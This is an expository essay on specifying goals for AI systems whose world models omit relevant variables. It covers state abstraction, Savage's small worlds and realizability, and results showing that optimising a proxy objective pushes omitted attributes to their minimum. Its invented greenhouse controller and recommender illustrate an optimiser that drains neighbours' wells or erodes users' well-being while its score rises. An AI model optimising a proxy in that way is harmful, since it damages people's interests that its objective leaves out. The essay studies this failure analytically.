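# Specifying AI goals over partial world models that omit relevant variables

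## Goals, world models and what a model can leave out

A world model is the representation an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. An AI system that plans uses its world model to predict the results of candidate actions, scores those results against a goal, and carries out the action that scores highest. Its designers have to define that goal using the variables in the model. Every model of a real setting omits some variables, and the goal cannot refer to them.

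In an invented example, a computer runs a commercial greenhouse using a model that includes only temperature, the water given to the plants, and the crop yield in kilograms. The computer's goal is a high yield, and it controls the vents, the heaters and a pump that draws groundwater from a borehole. The neighbours care a good deal about that groundwater, which also supplies their wells, but the model leaves out the water table. It also leaves out mould, which can ruin a crop in warm, damp air. More oddly, the grower wants healthy plants, but the model has no variable for plant health, only for yield.

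Groundwater and mould are omitted variables here, which are features of the world that matter to the outcome or its value but are absent from the model or the objective. The model also lacks the concept of a healthy plant, which is a gap in its ontology, the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world.

### States, actions and utilities

Some of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. A state is a description of the situation at one moment (22 degrees, 40 litres a day, 900 kilograms picked so far). An action is something the agent can do next, such as opening a vent, and a policy is a rule that picks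 an action for each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, here the kilograms picked that day. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so knowing last week's temperatures would not improve a prediction of the next state.

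The rest comes from decision theory. Utility is a number attached to an outcome, higher for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. The expected value of an action is the average of the numbers it might yield, each weighted by its probability. If venting gives 100 kilograms in a dry week and 60 in a wet one, and a dry week has probability 3/4, the expected yield is 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the version due to the statistician Leonard Savage, in which the expected utility of an act f is

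U(f) = Σ P(sᵢ) · u(f(sᵢ)),

where the sᵢ are possible states of the world, P(sᵢ) their probabilities, and f(sᵢ) the outcome of the act in each. Savage's states are narrower than those of reinforcement learning. They cover only what the agent cannot control, such as the weather.

The formula leads to sensible choices only if it uses good lists of states and outcomes. Outcomes have to be "maximally specific in every way that matters", as the encyclopedia puts it. For someone who enjoys lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones, "I drink lemonade" cannot be a single outcome, because its value depends on the weather. *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich 2018) describes an ideal in which outcomes capture everything that ultimately matters and states capture everything that influences outcomes. The greenhouse model falls short on both because its outcomes omit groundwater and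 its states omit mould.

### The model as a map

Let w be a state of the world in full detail and φ(w) the model state that represents it. In the greenhouse, φ(w) = (temperature, water, yield), and the model omits everything else about w. A model is partial if φ maps many different world states to the same model state. A goal over such a model is a function u(φ(w)). The people concerned rank world states by the true utility U(w), which may depend on any of the details that φ discards.

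If φ(w₁) = φ(w₂), then u(φ(w₁)) = u(φ(w₂)) for any function u. Suppose the controller watered from a rain tank in w₁ and from the borehole in w₂, lowering the neighbours' wells by two metres. Temperature, water and yield (900 kilograms) are the same in both, so the goal gives w₁ and w₂ the same utility however it weights these variables. The same problem arises under uncertainty, because two plans that give the same probabilities over model states have the same expected utility.

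A goal that ignores groundwater can favor a world where it has run out. In a third world, w₃, the yield is 905 kilograms and the wells are dry. A goal that rises with yield ranks w₃ above w₁. Because u doesn't depend on groundwater, five extra kilograms of tomatoes outweigh any loss of it. How much harm this does depends on whether U distinguishes the merged worlds and whether the controller's actions can lead from one to another, so a map that merges only worlds nobody needs to tell apart does no harm.

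Reinforcement learning researchers build such maps on purpose, because learning is easier with fewer states, and call this state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple example in which φ keeps only the y coordinate of a position, so all positions at the same height become one state. A policy built on φ must behave identically in all world states that share a model state, as *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states explicitly. The value loss is the difference in value between the best unrestricted policy and the best abstract one.

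Omitting a variable can harm prediction as well as choice. The usual method, which *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) follows, sets the rewards and transition probabilities of each model state to weighted averages over the world states merged into it. The weights can be any probability distribution. Suppose misting the plants adds 5 kilograms to the week's yield in a clean greenhouse and reduces it by 30 in a mouldy one. With weights of 90 per cent clean and 10 per cent mouldy, the model predicts a gain of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 kilograms. But misting spreads mould. After a month of it the right weights might be half and half, and the same action in the same model state would then lose 12.5 kilograms on average. What happens next depends on the history and the controller's own policy, neither of which the model state records. *Predictive Representations for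 Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example of this kind, in which merging two states makes it impossible to build an abstract Markov decision process faithful to the original.

### Four gaps

The objective u omits the groundwater, although people value it. An objective can omit something even when the model tracks it well. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall but have no information that scratches are bad. If the greenhouse model included the water table, its designers could simply add a term to u. Because it doesn't, they would have to widen φ first. A falling water table is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its objective neither specifies nor counts. Another is the spray from a self-driving car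 that drives through puddles at speed to shorten the trip. A system that maximises a score might leave alone the things the score omits, or it might use them up.

Mould is missing from the dynamics, the part of the model that predicts what actions do. The objective can be faultless even with a gap like this. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The software had no information that edging forward would startle the birds away, and the developers later added it. The main questions about such a gap are how wrong the predictions are and whether more data from the same sensors could ever correct them.

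An omitted variable can be both a missing value and a missing cause. If the borehole runs dry, for example, groundwater also becomes a cause of crop loss that the model leaves out.

The model has no term for a healthy plant. The designers could fit a gauge for the water table or a spore counter for the mould, but no gauge measures health. Nor can a rule about temperature, water and yield pick out the healthy plants, because a plant forced with fertiliser may crop heavily while it is dying and a sound one may crop lightly in its first year. Dietrich distinguishes two ways in which a set of concepts can be inadequate. If a planner siting a nuclear power station on an island never thinks of a tsunami, the list of possible states is not exhaustive. The list is too coarse if it includes a tsunami but doesn't distinguish which side it arrives from. Some gaps come from inattention or convenience,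 while the most extreme come from what Dietrich calls radical unawareness, an inability in principle to imagine or represent the thing at all. Gaps in vocabulary raise the questions of how anyone can state a goal to an agent that lacks the terms for it, and what happens to a goal when a better model drops the terms it used.

Suppose, lastly, that the designers add a variable for moisture at root depth, but the only probe sits near the surface. Root moisture is then a latent variable, meaning that it is in the model but the controller must infer it rather than observe it directly. The controller can spread probability over its possible values, average over them, and work out whether a second probe would be worth its price. It can do none of this for mould, because the model has no variable for it. Reinforcement learning has a standard formalism for latent variables, the partially observable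 Markov decision process, in which the questions are what to infer and when to gather more information. This is the best understood of the gaps, and it is a mistake to treat the others as instances of it.

### Why the model is smaller than the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a designer cannot make an agent's world model fully complete by adding variables if the agent is part of that world. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind can hold the whole game along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy acts in real life and is part of the world she has to model. To model that world in every detail, she would need a self-model as big as she is, which would leave no room for the rest of the world.

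Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the point in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They represent the agent as an automaton running inside a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by one local rule. The agent's capacity is limited by the size of its finite internal state, while the process around it has infinitely many possible states, so there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot realise, however large it is. Wolpert (2007) earlier derived limits on devices that predict the universe containing them, in *Physical limits of inference*. Those limits hold whatever the laws of physics are, and in a restricted sense they count against Laplace's idea that enough knowledge of the present would allow unerring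 prediction of the future.

These results concern the last detail, but a greenhouse controller's model leaves out far more than that. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that, in practice, designers cannot list every condition an action needs in order to work (the qualification problem) or everything that follows from it (the ramification problem), and that planning with a fuller model takes more computing. These omissions don't necessarily matter, since a thermostat omits nearly everything and still keeps the room warm.

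An agent's model may not always be smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might store the true physics and initial conditions of its universe, yet be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. The agent couldn't plan the watering from that, so it would fall back on high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, which are partial. They add that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models. If so, even an agent with perfect physics needs a partial model to represent its goal.

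### Realizability

Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. Failure of this assumption is called misspecification. If an agent can store only partial models, none of its hypotheses is the true environment. Some might still be exactly right about the quantities they cover, but only if the omitted variables don't affect those quantities, which is not the case in the greenhouse example.

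*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that when this assumption holds, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule is guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities, even in an environment that keeps changing.

Without it, a weaker guarantee still holds. Let a hypothesis h have starting probability P(h) and assign probability h(e) to a run of data e. The agent's overall prediction is a mixture of its hypotheses, so it assigns e a probability of at least P(h) · h(e). Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total prediction loss exceeds that of h by at most log(1/P(h)). For a hypothesis with a starting probability of 1/1024, that is ten bits, however long the run. The agent therefore predicts almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but this guarantee is of little use if none of them includes mould.

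Little else is guaranteed. Demski and Garrabrant warn that probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages and of latent variables may be far off, and the agent may fail to identify what causes what. Its beliefs may also never settle. Suppose the controller considers two hypotheses, that a misted bed does well with probability one third or with probability two thirds. Both are wrong, because the true probability is one half, independently for each bed. Each good bed doubles the odds in favour of the higher figure and each bad bed halves them. Since good and bad beds are equally likely, the odds keep rising and falling, and the controller swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

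Even a very wide set of hypotheses can leave out the true world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, weighs every computable environment, yet Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing optimality results for its actions still assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among its hypotheses. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers contains it. Meulemans and colleagues have since designed idealised agents whose hypotheses do include the true universe, with the agent in it. These agents rely on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the same device, and that randomise where a definite answer would contradict itself. So being part of the world does not by itself prevent an agent from having the true world among its hypotheses. But agents of this type need unlimited processing power, so the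 objection still applies to any agent that someone could build.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage meant his decision theory only for "small worlds", where a decision-maker can consider in advance every situation she might face, and that he called it "preposterous" to apply the theory elsewhere.

But realizability concerns prediction, and only some of the greenhouse's problems are failures of prediction. Mould is one, but unobserved root moisture need not be, because the true environment can be among the hypotheses even when one of its quantities is hidden. A controller with a perfect model of the world, including the water table, would satisfy realizability but could still pump the neighbours' wells dry, because the fault would be in u.

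## When leaving a variable out does no harm

A greenhouse controller can safely ignore the colour of the door, because the colour doesn't affect how anyone judges the outcome or what the vents and heaters do. If a partial model omits only variables that affect neither how people judge the outcome nor what the available actions do, the plan that is best in the model is also best in the world.

### The value condition and the prediction condition

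As before, φ(w) is the model state that represents the world state w. The value condition is that true utility depends on w only through φ(w), so that U(w) = u(φ(w)) for some function u. The prediction condition is that the probability of the next model state depends only on the present model state and the action:

P(φ(w′) = m′ | w, a) = p(m′ | φ(w), a).

The controller also has to use that u as its goal and that p for its predictions, since a model can include the right variables but still get the numbers wrong.

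The proof works backwards from the end of the plan. Let V₀(w) be the true utility of ending in w. By the value condition it equals v₀(φ(w)), where v₀ is just u. With one step left, the expected true utility of action a is

Σ P(w′ | w, a) · V₀(w′) = Σ p(m′ | φ(w), a) · v₀(m′),

where the left-hand sum runs over world states and the right-hand sum over model states. To get from left to right, group the next world states by the model state they share. All the worlds in a group have the same value, and the prediction condition gives the group's total probability. The right-hand side contains nothing about w except φ(w), so the same action is best in every world state that shares a model state. The highest value available with one step left therefore also depends only on φ(w), and the argument repeats for two steps, three steps and so on.

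This comparison includes the plans of an agent that could see everything φ discards. When both conditions hold, seeing the whole world would not improve the controller's choices.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If mould cut every crop by 20 kilograms whatever the controller did, a model without mould would give the controller wrong predictions, but the controller would still choose the best plan if it maximised expected yield.

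Groundwater breaks the value condition because the neighbours care about it, yet omitting it can still be harmless. Let z be the omitted part of the world, and suppose that

U(w) = u(φ(w)) + k · g(z),

where g scores the omitted part and k is its weight. The expected true utility of a plan is then E[u(φ(w))] + k · E[g(z)]. If no action affects z, the second term is the same number for every plan and drops out of every comparison. A controller whose pump draws only on a rain tank can maximise yield however much the neighbours value their wells, provided the prediction condition still holds.

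Omitting a variable that the controller cannot affect can still do harm if the variable's contribution is not simply added to the rest of the objective. Suppose the model omits the price of tomatoes. A week's heating costs £6 and adds 5 kilograms to the crop, so it loses £1 if tomatoes sell at £1 a kilogram and gains £4 if they sell at £2. The price multiplies the yield, so the best action depends on the price even though no action changes it.

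### A ranking that flips at 0.4

Suppose action A scores 10 in the model and doesn't change the omitted variable, while action B scores 12 and lowers that variable by 5. If each unit of the omitted variable has weight k, the true values are 10 for A and 12 − 5k for B. The controller picks B whatever k is, because its model doesn't include k.

B is the better action when k is below 0.4, so the omission does no harm there even though it violates the conditions. Above 0.4, the true ranking reverses and choosing B loses 5k − 2, which is 0.5 when k is 0.5 and 3 when k is 1.

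The threshold weight is the gain in score divided by the damage, which is 2/5 here. An action that gained 2 and did 500 units of damage would be a mistake at any weight above 0.004. A strong optimiser searching many actions may well find one like it.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, considers the same problem in human decisions. If people took the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme, each person would have to choose a single policy for the rest of life, in minute detail, against every possible state of the world. Savage calls this idea preposterous and adds that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate small problems and solve those, and Savage wanted to know when the solution to the small problem is right.

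In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. Each option is a gamble once Jones describes it fully, although all three look like sure things. The convertible is fragile, and worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm. An illness in the family would make either car a mistake, while high inflation would make either a good purchase.

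Savage builds this into his definitions. Each grand-world state s is fully detailed. A small-world state is a set of grand-world states, grouped as they are under φ. A small-world consequence, such as "the convertible", is an act in the grand world, and its value varies with s.

A small world is a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the seven postulates of Savage's theory, so that choices within it look like those of someone maximising expected utility. It is a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world. Savage found, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities of a pseudo-microcosm always agree, but the probabilities may not. Let P(B) be the grand-world probability of an event B, and let g and h be two small-world consequences, with h the better. The probability that a person's small-world choices reveal is

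Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Q is higher than P for events in which more than usual is at stake.

In Savage's counterexample, the grand world is a square with sides of length 1, every point (x, y) is equally likely, and the small world records only x. Each prize is either nothing or a multiple of a prize worth h(x, y). If h(x, y) = x, the prize is worth more towards the right, so choices in the small world imply a probability of 3/4 that x exceeds 1/2, although the true probability is 1/2.

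Someone with those preferences makes no mistake, because the preferences come from the grand world. But a designer could go wrong by assembling a small world from parts, with probabilities from data and utilities from a separate judgement. The prize is worth 1/2 on average, so this designer would value a bet on either half of the square at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, when the bet on the right half is worth 3/8 and the bet on the left half 1/8. Omitting the tomato price would mislead the greenhouse's designers in the same way if the price moved with the temperature, which their model includes.

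A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm only if the expected difference in value between any two consequences is the same whichever small-world event occurs. Savage admitted that this condition seems "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He could still point to clear cases, such as a lottery, which meets the condition because the numbers drawn have no bearing on what a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

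According to *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximise expected utility in a small world only if the gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Otherwise, they lead to a nonlinear rule. For example, if two greenhouses have separate planning models but pump from the same aquifer, their gambles are not independent, and neither model would include the connection.

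### Shafer and Joyce

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects that people construct their probabilities and preferences along with their small worlds. On this view, there may be no finished set of grand-world preferences for a small world to match. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the decision at hand to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. This analogy is sometimes convincing, but another kind of argument can be better. It is excellent for Savage's lottery, where mixing the tickets makes the draw independent of everything else, but nothing in a greenhouse ensures that kind of independence.

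A more technical objection is to Savage's assumption that, for every consequence, some act produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, use Savage's example of a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The assumption requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that, for acts with finitely many outcomes, the theory needs only two such constant acts of unequal value. This fixes the assumption but doesn't help show that a small world is a microcosm.

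In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce argues that a person's small-world choices must cohere with the choices they would make in the grand world. Joyce has also objected that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) takes up this objection.

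Expected utility can meet Joyce's standard. If the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the detailed outcomes it covers, the coarse and detailed calculations agree. In the example above, this means replacing B's 12 with 12 − 5k. But the weights must be the probabilities given the act, so a crop's utility may have to depend on the source of its water, which a goal of the form u(φ(w)) does not allow.

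Joyce's standard seems right for a machine's goal when the omitted variable is a plain fact. The neighbours' wells run dry whether or not a small world includes them. Shafer's objection is stronger for k, because the neighbours may never have settled how many tomatoes a metre of groundwater is worth.

### State abstraction and its loss bounds

These conditions have a close counterpart in reinforcement learning. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) describes five types of exact abstraction. One type merges two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each model state. These are the value and prediction conditions, with a reward at each step instead of a utility at the end.

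Another type of abstraction merges states more freely, by comparing their optimal Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then behaving optimally, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. If two states have the same Q-value for each action, an agent can treat them as one without losing any reward. David Abel, Ellis Hershkowitz and Michael Littman illustrate this in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* with a grid called Upworld, ten rows high and four columns wide, in which the agent earns reward only at the top. Moving sideways never brings the agent closer to the top, so the model can omit the column without harm, however wide the grid is. In Upworld, this reduces the model from 40 states to 10.

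Exact matches are rare, however. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, the same researchers found no two states with identical Q-values, so exact abstraction merged nothing. Their main theorem covers states that are merely similar. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then the policy that is best in the model loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in the full problem, from any starting state. The proof has three steps. Q-values computed in the model are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The model may therefore overrate the action it selects by that much and underrate the best action by as much again, which makes the selected action worse by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The agent can make such an error at every step, and the discounted sum of the errors gives the bound.

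The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an agent that solves the abstract problem exactly. No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. At γ = 0.95, the value in all their experiments, an ε of just 0.025 is enough.

In practice, merging states often lost less value than the bound allows. In a ten-state chain, merging reduced the number of states with no loss of value. In the random problem, value fell smoothly as more states merged. In Taxi, where the agent must pick up and deliver passengers, merging did not hurt performance until ε reached about 0.025, after which performance dropped sharply. Once merging discards something the agent needs to reach the goal, the agent can earn no reward at all.

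A designer would more naturally ask whether merged states have similar rewards and transitions, since answering that doesn't require the solution to the full problem. The bound for this case is far weaker:

2ε · (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of states in the full problem. With γ = 0.95 and only 100 states, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013. For anything like the real world, with its enormous number of states, this bound is no practical help.

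Both bounds measure loss in the full problem's reward. If that reward counts only kilograms of tomatoes, the loss can be zero even if the wells run dry. The theorems cover omitted values only if the full problem's reward is the true utility.

### Models that are right only about value

A model can also omit anything it doesn't need for accurate value estimates. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) makes such estimates the aim of model learning. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, a Bellman update replaces v(s) with the expected immediate reward under π plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same updates for all of them.

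This is less demanding than predicting the next state correctly. Suppose v only counts kilograms. A model that predicts 90 kilograms with certainty gives the same update as one that predicts 100 with probability 3/4 and 60 with probability 1/4, so a model can leave out the weather that separates good weeks from bad. If the grower's contract has a penalty for weeks below 70 kilograms, v has to reflect the penalty, and the two models are no longer equivalent.

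Adding policies and functions to the set leaves fewer acceptable models. The expected value of a function that is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere is the probability of that state, so a model that matches the environment for every function and policy must get every probability right. Grimm argues that the value equivalence principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model, and that it can yield simpler models without losing performance. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) contrasts the principle with classical model learning, which ignores how the model will be used and may use capacity on irrelevant detail.

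A variable is relevant here only if it affects the reward the designers supplied. A model trained to plan for yield gains nothing by tracking the water table if the water table never affects yield.

### Checking the conditions

The value and prediction conditions are hard to check from inside the model because both compare worlds that the model represents identically. Ordinary sensor data can show that the prediction condition fails. If last week's misting helps to predict this week's yield even after allowing for the present readings, the model has left out something relevant to prediction. Finding no such pattern is much weaker evidence that the condition holds, since the greenhouse may not have had mould yet. Sensor readings cannot test the value condition, because they are identical in merged worlds and contain nothing about what the neighbours want.

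The loss bounds take ε as given. In their experiments, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman solved the full problem before merging states. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that exact abstraction often requires this, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* deals with the more realistic case in which the agent must estimate an abstraction's quality from data. But such an estimate can only assess the omission of recorded variables.

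One way around this is to study a single case thoroughly and reuse the answer. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an algorithm for transferring an abstraction from one problem to others. A grower could fit one greenhouse with every available instrument, learn which variables are safe to ignore, and leave them out of the models for the other greenhouses. But another greenhouse might differ in exactly the variables its model leaves out.

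In *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) finds a related fault in Savage's account. Savage describes a small world as one that neglects some distinctions between states, but a real decision-maker may be unaware of those distinctions and so cannot neglect them. Modica's agent suspects that its model is incomplete. It therefore rates an act that seems certain to bring a very good outcome slightly below the outcome itself, and an act that seems certain to bring a very bad outcome slightly above it. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the agent trusts its model. This caution is sensible, but it doesn't indicate which variable is missing.

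In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) derive conditions on beliefs and preferences that separate the propositions an agent is aware of from the rest, so that its limited model can serve as an adequate small world. But an agent cannot itself check that its decision is separate from something it has no concept of.

People outside the model can sometimes settle the question easily. If the pipes connect the pump only to the rain tank, the pump cannot lower the wells, so nobody has to find out how much the neighbours value them. But people will check the pipes only if they have already thought of the wells.

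## Objectives that omit things people value

In the choice between actions A and B, the higher-scoring action happened to damage something the score left out. When an optimiser searches many actions, such damage doesn't require a coincidence. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

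An objective that ignores a variable gives the optimiser no direct reason to change it, but can still lead the optimiser to change it indirectly. The greenhouse controller's goal doesn't reward a low water table, but each extra litre from the borehole adds to the crop, so the highest-scoring plan keeps pumping until the water runs out or the plants can take no more. Russell qualified his claim with "often" and "may", and gave no proof.

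### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a model in which the indirect pressure is always present. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute people care about. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same.

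Resources are limited, so the world can only be in states s with C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C measures how much a state demands. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, and a state is feasible if it satisfies the constraint and all the lower bounds.

The designers give the robot a proxy objective Ũ that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). They may be unable to measure the others, or there may be too many to list. This is a subset proxy, and it corresponds to a goal u(φ(w)) in which φ keeps those J attributes and discards the rest. Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing in the J attributes.

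The robot starts from a state s⁽⁰⁾ and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that optimisation is complete, meaning the proxy score eventually approaches the highest value any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. They don't otherwise restrict the robot's route or algorithm.

The strongest assumption, the one about C, is that all attributes compete for the same limited resources, so giving up some of one always frees resources for another. If the greenhouse pump draws only on a rain tank, tomatoes and groundwater don't compete, and the model doesn't apply. The model also doesn't cover omitted attributes that help the objective. For example, keeping plants healthy helps a controller maximise yield over ten years, even though its goal never mentions health.

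### Theorem 1

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the state converges to some s*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in s*.

The proof is by contradiction. Since optimisation is complete and Ũ is continuous, s* has the highest proxy score of any feasible state. Suppose that some omitted attribute k is above its lower bound in s*. Lowering k by a small enough ε keeps it above the bound and leaves the score unchanged, because Ũ does not depend on k. But C is strictly increasing, so it is now below 0. Since C is continuous, an attribute j that the proxy includes can then rise by some small δ without breaking the constraint. The new state is feasible and scores higher than s*, which contradicts s* having the highest score.

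This proof doesn't refer to true utility. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people don't value at all but that usually accompanies something they do value. If true utility is x, the proxy is y, and both draw on the same budget, maximising y pushes x to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before optimisation.

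Minimising an omitted attribute doesn't always reduce true utility, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes share a budget, x + y ≤ 5, and their lower bounds can be set at 0. True utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, where true utility is 10, the highest value possible. Each unit of budget adds twice as much true utility when spent on y as on x, so the best plan spends nothing on x.

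### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Each attribute has a lower bound of 0 here, because a sum of squares increases with each attribute only when the attributes are not negative.

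Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is their sum and the system starts with a chronological feed at (2, 2, 6, 6), which is low on revenue and engagement quality but high on diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 80, so a fifth of the budget is unused. The table shows one route from there to the highest proxy score.

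| Point on the route | State | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| All of the budget in use | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Close to the end | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| Best state for the proxy | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses unspent budget, and everyone gains. It then takes from diversity and well-being, which is still worthwhile until all four attributes reach 5. After that, the trade-off gets steadily worse. At (7, 7, 1, 1), a small gain in revenue requires giving up seven times as much diversity, and true utility is back where it started. Over the last stretch, true utility falls by 12 per cent while the score rises by 1 per cent. The score rises throughout, so designers who watched only the score would not see the decline.

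Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point with a quantity called sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility that a little more of it brings, divided by the extra budget it takes. In the recommender, an attribute at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 1/4 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. The two sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point diversity has the higher one.

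Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of attributes, and true utility eventually fell below its starting value each time.

The rise and fall in the table depends on the starting point. From (5, 5, 5, 5), optimizing the same proxy would lower true utility from the start. From (0, 0, 0, 0), the system could raise revenue and engagement directly to 7.07 each, and true utility would increase throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about trained language models, that an imperfect proxy can come with steady improvement, immediate decline, or a rise and then a fall.

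### Theorem 2 and compactness

Diversity and well-being can't go below 0, so the recommender's true utility can't fall below 14.1 at the end of this route. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the outcome could be if omitted attributes were able to fall further.

It depends on a condition called compactness. For every level of true utility, the set of states that meet the resource constraint and have at least that much utility, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. In a space of attributes, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. This set always includes its boundary because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires that the set not extend forever. This means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the resource constraint or has less utility than the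 chosen level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if compactness holds, complete optimisation of any subset proxy of the kind described can eventually bring true utility to or below any given level, however low. This happens whenever the lower bound of at least one omitted attribute is below a threshold, which may depend on the proxy, the attribute and the level.

The proof resembles the first one. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with at least the chosen level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound allows it, lowering the omitted attribute slightly from that state and raising a mentioned one gives a new state that scores higher than any of them. A robot that optimises completely must then eventually exceed the old maximum for good, and every state it visits from that point on has less than the chosen level of utility.

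The converse also holds. If compactness fails, then for some level of utility, some attribute of the world can change without limit while utility stays at or above that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a route along which the proxy's score rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to that level.

Another example of Neth's gives a feel for the theorem. People care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and the constraint is

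2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness and true utility both end at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and true utility at about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, happiness still ends at 4.32, but true utility ends at about −95.7. The optimiser reduces beauty as far as the bound allows, even though this adds at most 0.07 to happiness.

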